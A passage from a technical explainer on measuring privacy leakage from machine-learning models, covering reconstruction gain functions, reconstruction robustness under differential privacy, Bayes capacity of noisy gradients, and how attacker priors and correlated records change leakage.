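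A publisher may only want to know whether a developer trained on the publisher's collection as a whole. If the documents were either all used or all left out, weak evidence from each one adds up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. When the gain instead counts correct answers for a list of people, evidence about one person helps the attacker guess another's membership only if their memberships are related.

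The collection test still needs comparable documents that the developer didn't use. In the experiment, the model also got better at predicting scientific papers that nobody had inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. This effect was larger than the extra improvement from inserting a particular paper. An attacker without comparable documents could therefore wrongly accuse the developer of using a whole collection, and adding more documents to the test wouldn't correct the mistake.

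For text, it can be unclear which datasets "contain" a record. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a lightly edited copy can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. Before defining a membership gain, the analyst has to decide whether such copies count.

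## How are reconstruction attacks written as gain functions?

An attacker who rebuilds a photograph or a medical record rarely gets every detail right, so the exact-guess gain is usually too strict for reconstruction. Let the secret X be the target's record, and let ℓ(x,w) be the error of the guess w when the true record is x. The reconstruction gain is 1 if ℓ(x,w) ≤ η and 0 otherwise, where η is the largest error that still counts as a success.

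The prior vulnerability under this gain is the baseline, κ:

κ = max over w of P(ℓ(X,w) ≤ η).

Here κ is the success rate of an attacker who never sees the output and submits the guess most likely to be close enough. Suppose the secret is a four-digit number on a licence plate, all 10,000 numbers are equally likely, and the error is the number of wrong digits. If every digit has to be right, κ is 0.01%. If one wrong digit is acceptable, each guess covers 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 numbers, and κ rises to 0.37%. Accepting more wrong digits makes success easier whether or not the attacker sees the output.

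Someone has to choose the error function and the threshold. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, call this a policy question and think the choice should capture the smallest leak that would significantly harm the person. For example, a reconstructed photograph of a car may be a breach if the license plate is legible, even when the background is wrong.

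### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues study an informed adversary who knows every training record but one, knows the training algorithm and receives the trained model. Without added noise, this adversary can often recover the missing record. If a company publishes the average of 100 salaries, anyone who knows 99 of them can work out the last. A similar subtraction recovers the missing record exactly from a linear or logistic regression, because the gradients of all the records sum to zero at the best-fitting parameters.

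Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train many models, each with a different stand-in for the missing record, and then train a second network to reconstruct the record from a model's weights. This recovered recognisable training images from classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

A mechanism has (η, γ)-reconstruction robustness, or ReRo, for a given prior and error function if no attack can reconstruct the target's record to within error η with probability above γ, whatever the other records are. So γ is an upper bound on the posterior vulnerability under the reconstruction gain.

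Pure differential privacy gives such a limit. Under it, replacing one record changes the probability of any output y by a factor of at most e^ε, so with the other records fixed, P(y|x) ≤ e^ε · P(y|x′) for all possible target records x and x′.

1. Averaging the right-hand side over x′, weighted by the prior, gives P(y|x) ≤ e^ε · P(y).
2. By Bayes' rule, P(x|y) ≤ e^ε · P(x), so no record becomes more than e^ε times as likely as before.
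3. As in the proof for pointwise maximal leakage, no attacker's expected gain can then grow by more than a factor of e^ε. Under the reconstruction gain it starts at κ, so the chance of success after the output is at most κe^ε.

This limit holds for each output separately, but ReRo only requires a limit on average over outputs. This weaker requirement lets ReRo cover Gaussian noise, under which a rare output can leak far more than a typical one. A later section covers the dispute over whether all success above κ should count as leakage.

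### Why a tiny baseline helps

If κ is one in a million and ε = 5, no attack succeeds with a probability above about 1.5 in 10,000, since e^5 is about 148. At the same ε, the limit in the previous section allows an attacker who starts with even odds to guess membership correctly up to 99.3% of the time. A mechanism could therefore let an attacker infer almost with certainty that somebody's photograph was in the training data, yet leave very little chance of reconstructing the photograph itself.

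The difference arises because a one-in-a-million chance can grow by a factor of a million, whereas an even chance can at most double. A limit of 148 therefore rules out nearly all of that millionfold growth. The limit stops ruling anything out only when ε reaches ln(1/κ), which is 13.8 here.

For records made of many numbers, κ can be extremely small. If the attacker knows only that the record is a list of d numbers whose length as a vector is at most 1, and considers all such lists equally likely, then κ = η^d. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and η = 1/2, even ε = 500 keeps the chance of success below 10^−18. Balle and colleagues prove a general version, which requires only that ε grow more slowly than d.

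But this attacker doesn't know what a handwritten digit looks like. An attacker who has narrowed the image down to ten equally likely candidates has κ = 0.1, and the bound κe^ε then reaches about 1 at ε = 2.3, where it no longer limits the attacker's success. Balle and colleagues see an advantage in describing the attacker with a single number, but the whole guarantee then depends on that number, and an analyst who sets κ too low will overstate the protection.

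For a list of m possible records and an exact guess, an older result from quantitative information flow gives a tighter limit:

success ≤ κ · m · e^ε / (m − 1 + e^ε).

With ten equally likely candidates and ε = 5, this limit is 94%. With two equally likely candidates, it becomes e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is also the limit for guessing membership when a record is equally likely to be in or out of the dataset. With a million candidates, it is almost equal to κe^ε.

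Balle and colleagues also prove a converse, that protection against exact reconstruction implies differential privacy if it holds even for attackers who start with only two candidate records. Suppose such an attacker considers one record e^ε times as likely as the other. Under ε-differential privacy, no output can make the less likely record a better guess, so the output doesn't help the attacker. In the disease survey, where e^ε is 3, a report of "diseased" raises a prior of 1/4 to exactly 1/2, which only produces a tie. Conversely, if the output never helps such an attacker, for any pair of records and any other data, then the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy.

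### A sharper bound from the trade-off function

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which does not satisfy any pure ε guarantee. For such mechanisms, Balle and colleagues rely on Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of the probability ratios instead of every ratio. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives a tighter bound by working directly with the output distributions.

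Imagine a test that decides whether an output came from training with the target's record or without it. The trade-off function f(a) is the lowest false-negative rate that any test can achieve with a false-positive rate of a. For the least favourable record and dataset, the bound is

success ≤ 1 − f(κ).

To see why, we can turn the reconstruction attack into a test that returns "with" whenever the attack's guess lands within η of a record x. If the target's record wasn't in the data, the output contains no information about it, so the test's false-positive rate is at most κ. The true-positive rate is the attack's success probability. Pure differential privacy limits the true-positive rate to e^ε times the false-positive rate, which gives κe^ε again. This version of the argument needs an ε that covers only adding or removing a record.

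If DP-SGD uses the whole dataset in every step, T steps with noise level σ give

1 − f(κ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Here is how the two bounds compare for σ = 1:

| Baseline κ | Steps | Bound from Rényi differential privacy | 1 − f(κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 52% | 38.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | no limit | 97% |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.074% | 0.055% |

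Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, report the same 38.9% and 97%.

To test how close real attacks come to the new bound, Hayes and colleagues give the attacker a shortlist of candidate records and the noisy gradient from every training step. The attacker subtracts the known records' gradients and picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the remainder. On CIFAR-10 with ten candidates, this attack succeeded almost as often as the bound allows. The Rényi bound placed no limit on the attacker's success at ε = 10 or ε = 100.

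An attacker without a shortlist does far worse. Hayes and colleagues also ran an attack that, given only the target image's size and pixel range, searches for an image whose gradients fit the noisy ones. It began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

Even for a fixed shortlist, the pair (ε, δ) doesn't determine the risk. Hayes and colleagues trained for 100 steps and varied the share of the data used in each step, tuning the noise to give (4, 0.00001)-differential privacy every time. With ten candidates and 1% of the data per step, the bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the actual rate was about 15%. With 99% per step, the figures were 35% and 32%. The risk varies because an (ε, δ) guarantee only bounds the curve of true-positive rates from above by a straight line, and curves under the same line can have different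 heights at κ.

### The Bayes capacity of a noisy gradient

Reconstruction risk can also be measured by Bayes capacity, which needs no estimate of κ. *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for a server that runs the training properly but also tries to reconstruct a participant's data. The server receives one noisy gradient, averaged over a batch of the participant's records, and tries to recover the exact batch. All realistic-looking batches are equally likely beforehand. With this uniform prior and the exact-guess gain, the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability equals the Bayes capacity.

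Only the last step of the procedure is random, which avoids the infeasible task of computing the capacity for a whole neural network. The participant calculates, clips and averages the gradients by fixed rules, then adds noise. If every clipped gradient can arise from some batch, these rules only reorder or repeat rows of the noise step's table. The largest entry in each column stays the same, so the whole procedure has the same capacity as the noise step. If some clipped gradients never arise, the noise step's capacity is an upper limit.

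In the 2025 paper, Biswas and colleagues use this to compare two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise perturbs every coordinate of the gradient independently. Von Mises-Fisher (VMF) noise scales the gradient to length 1 and then picks a random direction near it. A larger parameter k makes these directions cluster more tightly. For VMF noise, every direction is the most likely output for some gradient, so the capacity is the highest probability density times the surface area of the unit sphere. For Gaussian noise, the capacity has one part for outputs within the range of clipped gradients and another for outputs beyond it.

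They trained a small network with 13,700 parameters on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, in batches of 128. They converted the settings of both mechanisms to a common ε and then tried to rebuild the images with a published attack, which searches for images whose gradient points in the same direction as the observed one. Two measures scored the results. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between pixels, so a high value means a poor reconstruction. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images. These are the results for MNIST at a low and a high ε, with the logarithms of the capacities that follow from the published formulas:

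| ε | Noise | Accuracy | MSE | SSIM | ln(capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 86.6% | 3.92 | 0.105 | 284 |
| 0.49 | VMF, k = 75 | 33.0% | 4.40 | −0.004 | 75 |
| 112 | Gaussian, σ = 0.204 | 91.6% | 2.89 | 0.238 | 1,668 |
| 112 | VMF, k = 400 | 75.4% | 4.34 | 0.010 | 394 |

Without noise or clipping, the network reached 94.0% accuracy. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST. At ε = 0.49, Gaussian noise gave an accuracy of 74.9% and an MSE of 2.50, while VMF noise gave an accuracy of 45.0% and an MSE of 2.95.

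### Does capacity predict reconstruction?

Biswas and colleagues conclude that Bayes capacity predicts the risk of reconstruction better than (ε, δ) does. Their main evidence is that the two mechanisms behave very differently at equal ε, whereas MSE tends to fall as capacity rises when the results for both are plotted together. At every ε they tested, VMF noise has the lower capacity and leads to less accurate reconstructions.

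However, VMF noise had to be much stronger than Gaussian noise to reach the same ε, because the paper's ε for VMF noise assumes that changing one record could reverse the direction of the whole batch's gradient. Under Gaussian noise, clipping ensures that one record moves the average of 128 gradients only slightly. In 13,700 dimensions with k = 75, the direction after VMF noise has an average cosine of only about 0.005 with the true one, so it is almost perpendicular. That would explain both the poor reconstructions and the 33% accuracy.

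One way to test this is to compare runs with similar accuracy. With batches of 16, accuracy is roughly the same under the weakest VMF noise in the batch-size experiments (k = 400) and the strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 1.23). On MNIST, VMF noise gave 67% accuracy and an MSE of 4.04, while Gaussian noise gave 68% and 3.85. On Fashion-MNIST, VMF noise gave 56% and 2.76, while Gaussian noise gave 57% and 2.80. Most of the advantage of VMF noise disappears in this comparison, and the MSE on Fashion-MNIST slightly favours Gaussian noise.

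The published capacities also don't predict reconstruction across settings. For batches of 128, the log capacity is about 491 for VMF noise with k = 500 and 284 for Gaussian noise with σ = 1.23. Yet on MNIST the attack did worse against the VMF noise, with an MSE of 4.31 versus 3.92 and an SSIM of 0.014 versus 0.105.

Part of the problem may be the formula for Gaussian noise, which leaves out the batch size. In the algorithm, the participant divides the noise by the batch size, 128, when averaging the batch. With this smaller noise, the log capacity for σ = 1.23 is about 21,000, far above that of any VMF setting in the experiments. Capacity then ranks all the runs correctly, but no Gaussian run is close in capacity to a VMF run, so the experiments can't show whether two mechanisms with equal capacity carry equal risk.

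The results also depend on the attack. An older attack on the same gradients failed against both mechanisms even at their lightest noise, with an MSE of 0.293 for Gaussian noise and 0.290 for VMF noise on MNIST. Biswas and colleagues warn that capacity is an upper limit for all attacks, and that a mechanism with a lower capacity can do worse against a particular attack.

In their 2024 paper, Biswas and colleagues point out that capacity also covers attackers scored by MSE or SSIM, since it limits every gain function. This follows from the Miracle Theorem, but capacities this large give little information about such attackers. A limit of e^75 is informative only if the attacker's expected gain starts below e^−75 (about 3 × 10^−33) of its maximum. An attacker may be that unlikely to guess a batch of 128 images exactly, but is much more likely to produce something that vaguely resembles a handwritten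 digit.

So the evidence is better for the negative half of their claim. The results of Hayes and colleagues also support that half, because the risk changed at a fixed (ε, δ) even though the kind of noise stayed the same.

### From reconstruction to membership and back

An adversary who can reconstruct records accurately can always infer membership too. Suppose an informed adversary must decide which of two candidate records was in the data, and has a reconstruction attack whose error is less than half the distance between them. The adversary runs the attack and picks the candidate closer to the result. As Balle and colleagues note, this works whenever the error function obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. A defence that prevents this kind of membership inference therefore also prevents accurate reconstruction.

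The converse fails in general because a membership test only checks a record that the attacker supplies. An attacker who has only the model must find the right record among all possible ones, and even a good test makes too many mistakes in such a search. Suppose a test detects half of all members and wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000. If 1,000 of a million candidates are members, the test flags 500 members and 999 non-members.

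The November 2026 paper *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* restores the converse by letting the attacker design the distribution of the data. For a training set of n records and a small failure probability δ (not the δ of differential privacy), the game runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws a list of n²/δ candidate records.
2. The training set consists of n random draws from this list. The learner sees only these n records.
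3. The attacker receives the trained model, runs the membership test on every candidate, and outputs those that the test flags.

The long list makes it unlikely that the training set contains the same candidate twice. The attack depends on the test having a false-positive rate at most of order δ²/n². The expected number of false positives over the whole list is then of order δ, so with high probability every record in the output comes from the training set. If the test detects a share q of the members, and δ is small compared with q, the attacker recovers about qn records on average.

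This condition is strict. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the list has 100 million candidates and the test may wrongly flag only one non-member in 10 billion. Researchers usually report membership attacks at false-positive rates such as 1% or 0.1%. But the proof makes no assumption about how the learner works. The attack also counts as reconstruction in the sense that chance can't explain its success, because a random candidate from the list has only about a one-in-100,000 chance of being in the training set.

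An attacker cannot check every candidate if the number of possible records grows exponentially with their length. The paper therefore uses a distribution with a manageable number of categories, each containing exponentially many records. Within a category, some coordinates are fixed and the rest fall into blocks whose coordinates all share the same sign. The attacker reads the sign of each block from the trained model to get one candidate per category, then tests only these candidates.

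With this construction, the paper proves that accuracy and protection can conflict in stochastic convex optimisation, a class of learning problems in which the error is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters. If a learner achieves low error on every distribution with about as few examples as non-private learning requires, then on some distribution an attacker can efficiently recover a constant fraction of its training records. The attacker chooses that distribution for the particular learner. The proof also requires each record to have at least about n^8 coordinates, where n is the number of training records, which is 10^16 coordinates for 100 records. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any existing model is vulnerable.

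### How the similarity measure changes the result

Reconstruction experiments need an error function, and choosing a different one can reverse their conclusions. In the MNIST experiments of Biswas and colleagues, clipping without noise raised the MSE from 1.37 to 2.64, which suggests better protection, but it also raised the SSIM slightly, from 0.235 to 0.258, which suggests more exposure. The digits in the reconstructions were still easy to recognise.

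MSE depends strongly on brightness, which may have nothing to do with privacy. Ziller and colleagues examine an attacker who knows only the size of the images but can alter the model to make the gradient a copy of the image. DP-SGD clips this copy to length C and adds noise in proportion to C. With σ = 1, raising C from 1 to 10 raises the minimum expected MSE from 1 to 100. But the attacker can compensate by darkening the result, and for 1,000 pixels the largest expected correlation between the image and its reconstruction stays at 3.2%, because the image and the noise grow together.

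Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, compared ten attacks on image classifiers using several measures. One of these was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall distribution of the reconstructions with that of the training images. These are results for four attacks on a model with 20,000 training photographs of celebrities' faces:

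| Attack | FID (lower is better for the attacker) | SSIM (higher is better) | MSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 235 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| MI-Face | 337 | 0.023 | 0.126 |
| Inv-Alignment | 358 | 0.328 | 0.039 |
| DeepDream | 370 | 0.346 | 0.041 |

Of the four attacks, DeepDream is the worst by FID and the best by SSIM. Wen and colleagues looked at the images and judged DeepDream's and MI-Face's to be poor. They found that Inv-Alignment produced clear faces, while some of DeepInversion's images showed very little.

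A classifier's labels can also mislead. Some researchers count a reconstruction as successful if a separately trained model assigns it to the right person, but Wen and colleagues produced images that looked like random noise and still got the right label with confidence above 90%.

None of these scores measures how many people an attack exposes. An attacker could get a good average score by producing the same face repeatedly, if that face resembles one training image. Wen and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of training images that are the nearest match to at least one reconstruction. For one attack on the 20,000 faces, coverage was 24% when they used SSIM to find the nearest match and 0.6% when they used a measure based on MSE.

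They also asked the language model GPT-4o to judge which reconstruction looked most like a given training image. The reconstructions came from models trained on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 faces, each including that image. For an attack called Revealer, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the smallest training set 34% of the time and the one from the largest 5% of the time. By contrast, FID and SSIM both improved as the training set grew.

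A changing baseline may explain part of this disagreement. GPT-4o compared each reconstruction with one target, whereas the SSIM score is based on the most similar image in the training set. A larger training set is more likely to contain a good match by chance, so the score can rise even for an attacker who ignores the model.

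## How does leakage depend on what the attacker already knows?

The attacker in the previous sections usually knows the prior and the mechanism, has unlimited computing power, and sees the output but can't influence it. Unlimited computing power is a cautious assumption, as the first section explained. Knowledge of the mechanism is also cautious to assume, because an attacker who misunderstands it can't guess better than one who understands it.

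An analysis that assumes the attacker only observes can underestimate leakage. In federated learning, a dishonest server can alter the model so that a participant's gradient contains a copy of their image. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024), a classification of privacy attacks, therefore ranks attackers who can modify the intermediate steps of a computation above those who can only see them. To cover such an attacker, the analyst has to treat the altered procedure as a new mechanism and calculate its leakage separately.

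Assuming that the attacker knows the true prior is cautious about how often the attacker succeeds, but not about how much the report helps. In the disease survey, the true rate is 10%, and an attacker who knows this guesses a respondent's status correctly 90% of the time, with or without the report. An attacker who believes the rate is 60% guesses "diseased" without the report and is right 10% of the time. With the report, this attacker guesses the reported status and is right 75% of the time. The well-informed attacker is still right more often, but the report multiplies the mistaken attacker's success rate by 7.5. This factor can exceed the Bayes capacity of 1.5 because the capacity limits only attackers whose prior is correct.

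### Common and rare secrets

If p is the true rate of the disease, a report of "diseased" has a PML ratio of 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.5p), at least for p up to one half. The denominator is the overall probability of that report.

| Disease rate | Chance of disease after a report of "diseased" | Ratio | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 15 |
| 1% | 2.94% | 2.94 | 1.94 |
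| 0.1% | 0.299% | 2.994 | 0.199 |

As the disease becomes rarer, almost all reports of "diseased" come from healthy people whose answers the coin reversed, so the denominator approaches 0.25 and the ratio approaches 3, the value of e^ε in the survey's local differential privacy (LDP) guarantee. Saeidian and colleagues derive the same pattern for any secret with two values and symmetric errors, and conclude that skewed priors leak more. But the last column shrinks as the ratio grows, so the attacker remains least certain about the people with the largest ratio.

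The prior can matter more when the secret has many values. Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to k, and a program adds random whole-number noise to each answer. The probability of the noise falls by a factor of e^(−α/(k−1)) with each step away from zero. The program then changes any result below 1 to 1 and any result above k to k. This truncated geometric mechanism satisfies LDP with parameter α. Its most revealing outputs are at the ends of the scale, and Saeidian and colleagues show that no output has a PML above

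α · max(k − m, m − 1) / (k − 1),

where m is the average answer under the prior. If all answers are equally likely, m is in the middle of the scale and the limit is α/2.

With five possible answers and α = 2, LDP alone allows a ratio of up to e², or 7.4. Under a uniform prior, the limit of α/2 lowers this bound to e, or 2.7, and the largest actual ratio is 2.1. If 90% of people answer 1 and the other answers are equally common, the same mechanism with the same LDP parameter gives a ratio of 5.7 for an output of 5.

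### Side information can raise or lower leakage

Conditional PML describes an attacker who already has some side information z, such as a patient's symptoms. It compares beliefs before and after the output, with z included in both:

PML(y | z) = log of the maximum, over all secrets x with P(x|z) > 0, of P(x|y,z) / P(x|z).

Saeidian and colleagues give an example in which the secret X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker may first see a hint Z, which is the opposite of X with probability 3/5. The output is 0 with probability 1/2 if X and Z are equal, 1/3 if X = 0 and Z = 1, and 2/3 if X = 1 and Z = 0. These are the results for an output of 0:

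| Hint | Chance that X = 1 before the output | Chance that X = 1 after the output | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/5 | log(6/5) |
| 0 | 3/5 | 2/3 | log(10/9) |
| 1 | 2/5 | 1/2 | log(5/4) |

In the second row, a hint of 0 gives X = 1 a probability of 3/5. The probability of output 0 is therefore 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 3/5, and the ratio is (2/3) / (3/5) = 10/9. Because a hint of 0 already makes X = 1 more likely, the output mostly confirms what the attacker suspected. A hint of 1 makes X = 0 more likely, so the output corrects the attacker's belief more.

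The calculation is simpler if the hint and the output are related only through the secret. The ratio with the hint is then the ratio without it, multiplied by P(y) / P(y|z), provided that the secret with the largest ratio is still possible given the hint. The doctor in the first section had seen symptoms and put the chance of disease at 50%, which raises the probability of a "diseased" report from 0.3 to 0.5. The ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.5 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 1.5, so the report leaks less to the doctor than to a stranger, although the doctor still ends up far more certain that the patient has the disease. Evidence that lowers the chance of disease to 1% raises the ratio to 2.94.

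### Does protection against an informed adversary protect against everyone?

Balle and colleagues study an informed adversary, who knows every record except the target's. They chose this attacker partly because they expect a defence against it to work against weaker, more realistic ones too. This reasoning holds for the chance of success, since an attacker who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge. But leakage is measured from the attacker's starting point, which extra knowledge also raises.

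If the records are independent, a limit on leakage does carry over to attackers who know less. Let x and x′ be two possible values of the target's record, and let r be all the other records. Suppose P(y|x,r) ≤ e^ε · P(y|x′,r) for every r, as pure differential privacy (DP) requires when neighbouring datasets differ in one replaced record.

1. An attacker who doesn't know r has to average over it: P(y|x) = Σ P(r|x) · P(y|x,r), summed over all r.
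2. Since the records are independent, P(r|x) and P(r|x′) both equal P(r), so the averages for x and x′ use the same weights.
3. Each term for x is at most e^ε times the matching term for x′, so P(y|x) ≤ e^ε · P(y|x′).
4. The PML about the target's record is therefore at most ε for this attacker too.

Cummings and colleagues prove a similar result for reconstruction. Their weaker attacker knows the distribution from which all records were independently drawn, but none of the records. Reconstruction robustness against an informed adversary implies a form of robustness against this attacker, but the converse fails. For example, an informed adversary who knows 99 of 100 salaries can calculate the last one from the average, while the weaker attacker learns little about any one salary.

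When records depend on each other, the second step of the proof fails. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an example by Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which a patient, Bob, has a sensitive attribute with a value j between 1 and k, and the database contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. A hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise of scale 10, which satisfies DP with ε = 0.1. Anyone can find j by dividing the published number by 10,000 and rounding. This gives the wrong answer only if the noise exceeds 5,000 in magnitude, which has a probability of e^(−500).

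An informed adversary learns almost nothing from the same number, because the other records already reveal j. The leakage is close to its maximum for an attacker who doesn't know those records.

Saeidian and colleagues prove that for every ε above zero, some database and some ε-DP mechanism leak almost as much about one record as publishing that record would. In a numerical version of their construction, a factory has 101 workers, and one of them, the target, has a disease with probability 10%. Half the time, all the other workers have the same status as the target. Otherwise, every other pattern among them is equally likely. The factory publishes the share of workers who have the disease, with Laplace noise added at ε = 0.1.

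Suppose the published share is 100% or more, which the noise makes possible. If the target is healthy, the true share is usually zero or near one half, so such an output would need very large noise. The chance that the target is diseased therefore rises from 10% to about 94%, a ratio of 9.4. This ratio cannot exceed 10, and it gets closer to 10 as the number of workers grows. With independent records, the ratio would have been at most e^0.1, or about 1.1.

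The dependence in this example is extreme, but the proof also works if the probability that all n other workers match the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n, or to any fixed power of 1/n. The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, not how much a typical medical or census database leaks.

Dependence can also protect people. *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (2019) compares a weak attacker with a strong one when a database publishes a noisy statistic of two yes-or-no values. The weak attacker knows nothing about the second value, while the strong one knows that it is 1. Suppose the statistic is the sum, each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the Laplace noise gives ε = ln 3. The largest ratios for the first value are:

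| Relation between the two values | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always equal | 1.8 | 1 |
| Always opposite | 1 | 1 |

If the two values are always equal, their sum is 0 or 2, so the same noise has to hide a difference twice as large. If they are always opposite, the sum is always 1 and reveals nothing. In both cases, the strong attacker already knows the first value.

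*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) traces the disagreement between defenders and critics of differential privacy (DP) to two readings of its definition. On the causal reading, which Tschantz and colleagues defended in 2020, DP guarantees only that changing one person's record hardly changes the output. Defenders can therefore answer that the hospital meets this guarantee in Bob's case, since altering his record would change the count by at most one. The Bayesian reading concerns how much an attacker's beliefs about Bob change, and critics argue that on this reading DP covers only informed adversaries or independent records. Both sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about which inferences count as breaches, which a later section discusses.

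Assuming that the attacker knows more doesn't solve the problem. Kifer and Machanavajjhala compared attackers who lack one record, one attribute of a record, or a single bit of a record. A privacy definition that limits what the attacker missing one bit can infer may still allow more leakage to attackers who know less. For example, if changing any one bit can multiply an output's probability by at most e^ε, changing all the bits of a ten-bit record could multiply it by as much as e^(10ε).

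Cummings and colleagues have a more practical objection, that the informed adversary is often far too strong to help anyone choose ε. In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released synthetic data based on about 166,000 births in 2014, with ε = 9.98. Against an informed adversary, that guarantee allows a ratio of about 22,000. Cummings and colleagues describe three more plausible attackers:

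- A health organisation has complete records for its own members and wants to reconstruct the rest.
- A chain of baby shops can infer some fields, such as the baby's sex and birth date, from purchases and wants others.
- A curious neighbour or journalist has no records at all.

All three can also use the ministry's ordinary published statistics. The ministry's designers chose their limit of 10 for ε by looking at earlier releases from other fields, and Cummings and colleagues suggest that testing attacks like these would have made that limit meaningful. Even in this data, the records aren't all independent, because a mother who gave birth twice in 2014 has two records.

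### Attackers with wrong beliefs

An output can also make an attacker's guesses less accurate if they start with the wrong prior. Suppose an attacker believes that 30% of people in the disease survey are ill, when the true rate is 10%. Without the report, they guess "healthy" and are right 90% of the time. After a report of "diseased", they put the chance of disease at 56% and change their guess, although the true chance is only 25%. Their overall success rate falls to 75%.

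Such cases call for the separation that Soares and colleagues make in their measure of dynamic leakage, between the beliefs behind a guess and the probabilities that score it. They call the scoring probabilities the baseline. It should be the best-informed distribution available, and need not be certain about the secret. Let S(p, q) be the expected gain, under baseline p, of the guess that looks best under belief q. If several guesses tie, the attacker picks one of them at random. The leakage of an output is then

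S(posterior, posterior) − S(posterior, prior).

This measure is never negative, because no guess has a higher expected gain under the posterior than the one chosen for it. For example, the attacker with the correct prior gains 5 for identifying a diseased person and 1 for identifying a healthy one. After a report of "diseased", the new guess has an expected gain of 1.25 and the old guess 0.75, so the leakage is 0.5. After a report of "healthy", the guess stays the same and the leakage is zero. The average leakage is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the same as the ordinary difference between posterior and prior vulnerability. Soares and colleagues prove that the two are always equal, so their measure corrects the results for single outputs without changing the averages. In Bielova's example, where the drop in Shannon entropy gave a leakage of −0.33 bits, the new measure gives 3 bits.

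Negative values can still appear if the analyst knows more than the attacker. Soares and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives one disease a probability of 90% and two others 5% each. A test that is wrong 1% of the time comes back negative for the first disease. The doctor now gives that disease a probability of 1/12 and each of the others 11/24, and changes the diagnosis to one of the others. For the doctor, the leakage is 11/24 − 1/12 = 3/8. But if the analyst knows that the patient has the first disease, the old guess scores 1 and the new one 0, so the leakage is −1. The doctor acted rationally on a misleading result, and Soares and colleagues interpret the negative value as a gain in privacy.

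The choice of baseline needs a justification from outside the formula. Two probability distributions alone don't show which person is better informed, and the leakage is non-negative whichever one serves as the baseline. Soares and colleagues therefore require both beliefs to start from the same prior, and the less informed person's output to be a post-processed version of the other's. This excludes the survey attacker who believes the rate is 30%. We can still score that attacker against the true posterior, but after a report of "diseased" the score is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

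Saeidian and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that a guarantee can rest on the true distribution alone, whatever attackers believe, so designers don't have to analyse every possible mistake. The proof of the PML formula suggests why. If R is an output's largest ratio, seeing that output multiplies the true expected gain of any guess by at most R, however the attacker chose the guess. A mistaken attacker's true expected gain after seeing the output is therefore at most R times what a well-informed attacker could have expected before it. The attacker who believed in a 60% rate improved by a factor of 7.5, but only by learning what others already knew.

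### When the designer doesn't know the prior

A designer can estimate the prior, take the worst case over a family of plausible priors, or take the worst case over all priors. These are the largest ratios for the disease survey under each approach:

| What the designer assumes about the disease rate | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 2.5 |
| Between 5% and 20% | 2.73 |
| Anything above zero | Approaches 3 |

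Estimating the prior works best when the data come from a well-understood process. In *Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure*, Liu, Kawano and Cao (2026) consider a power company that receives estimates of the current in a line, from which an eavesdropper might infer a household's electricity use. The eavesdropper can work out the usual distribution of that use from the physics of the system and historical data, so Liu and colleagues take this distribution as the prior. They study the Kalman filter, the standard method for making accurate estimates from noisy measurements. If the secret is a linear function of the quantity being estimated and the company adds no noise, the Kalman filter leaks the most of all the stable linear estimators they consider. But an estimated prior can be wrong. If the designer of the survey estimates the disease rate as 10% and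 it is actually 1%, they will calculate the largest ratio as 2.5 when it is 2.94.

In their 2023 paper, Saeidian and colleagues allow for such errors by defining a guarantee that holds for every prior in a chosen set, such as all priors that keep some probability between two bounds. For the five-point scale with α = 2, knowing only that the average answer lies between 2 and 4 lowers the limit on the ratio from 7.4 to e^1.5, or 4.5.

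For one person's answer, the worst case over all priors is the LDP limit, which is often acceptable. For a whole database, those priors include some in which thousands of records depend on Bob's. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no mechanism can be both useful and private under every distribution of the data. To publish anything useful about a database, a designer therefore has to rule out some priors, for example by assuming that records are independent, as in the proof above.

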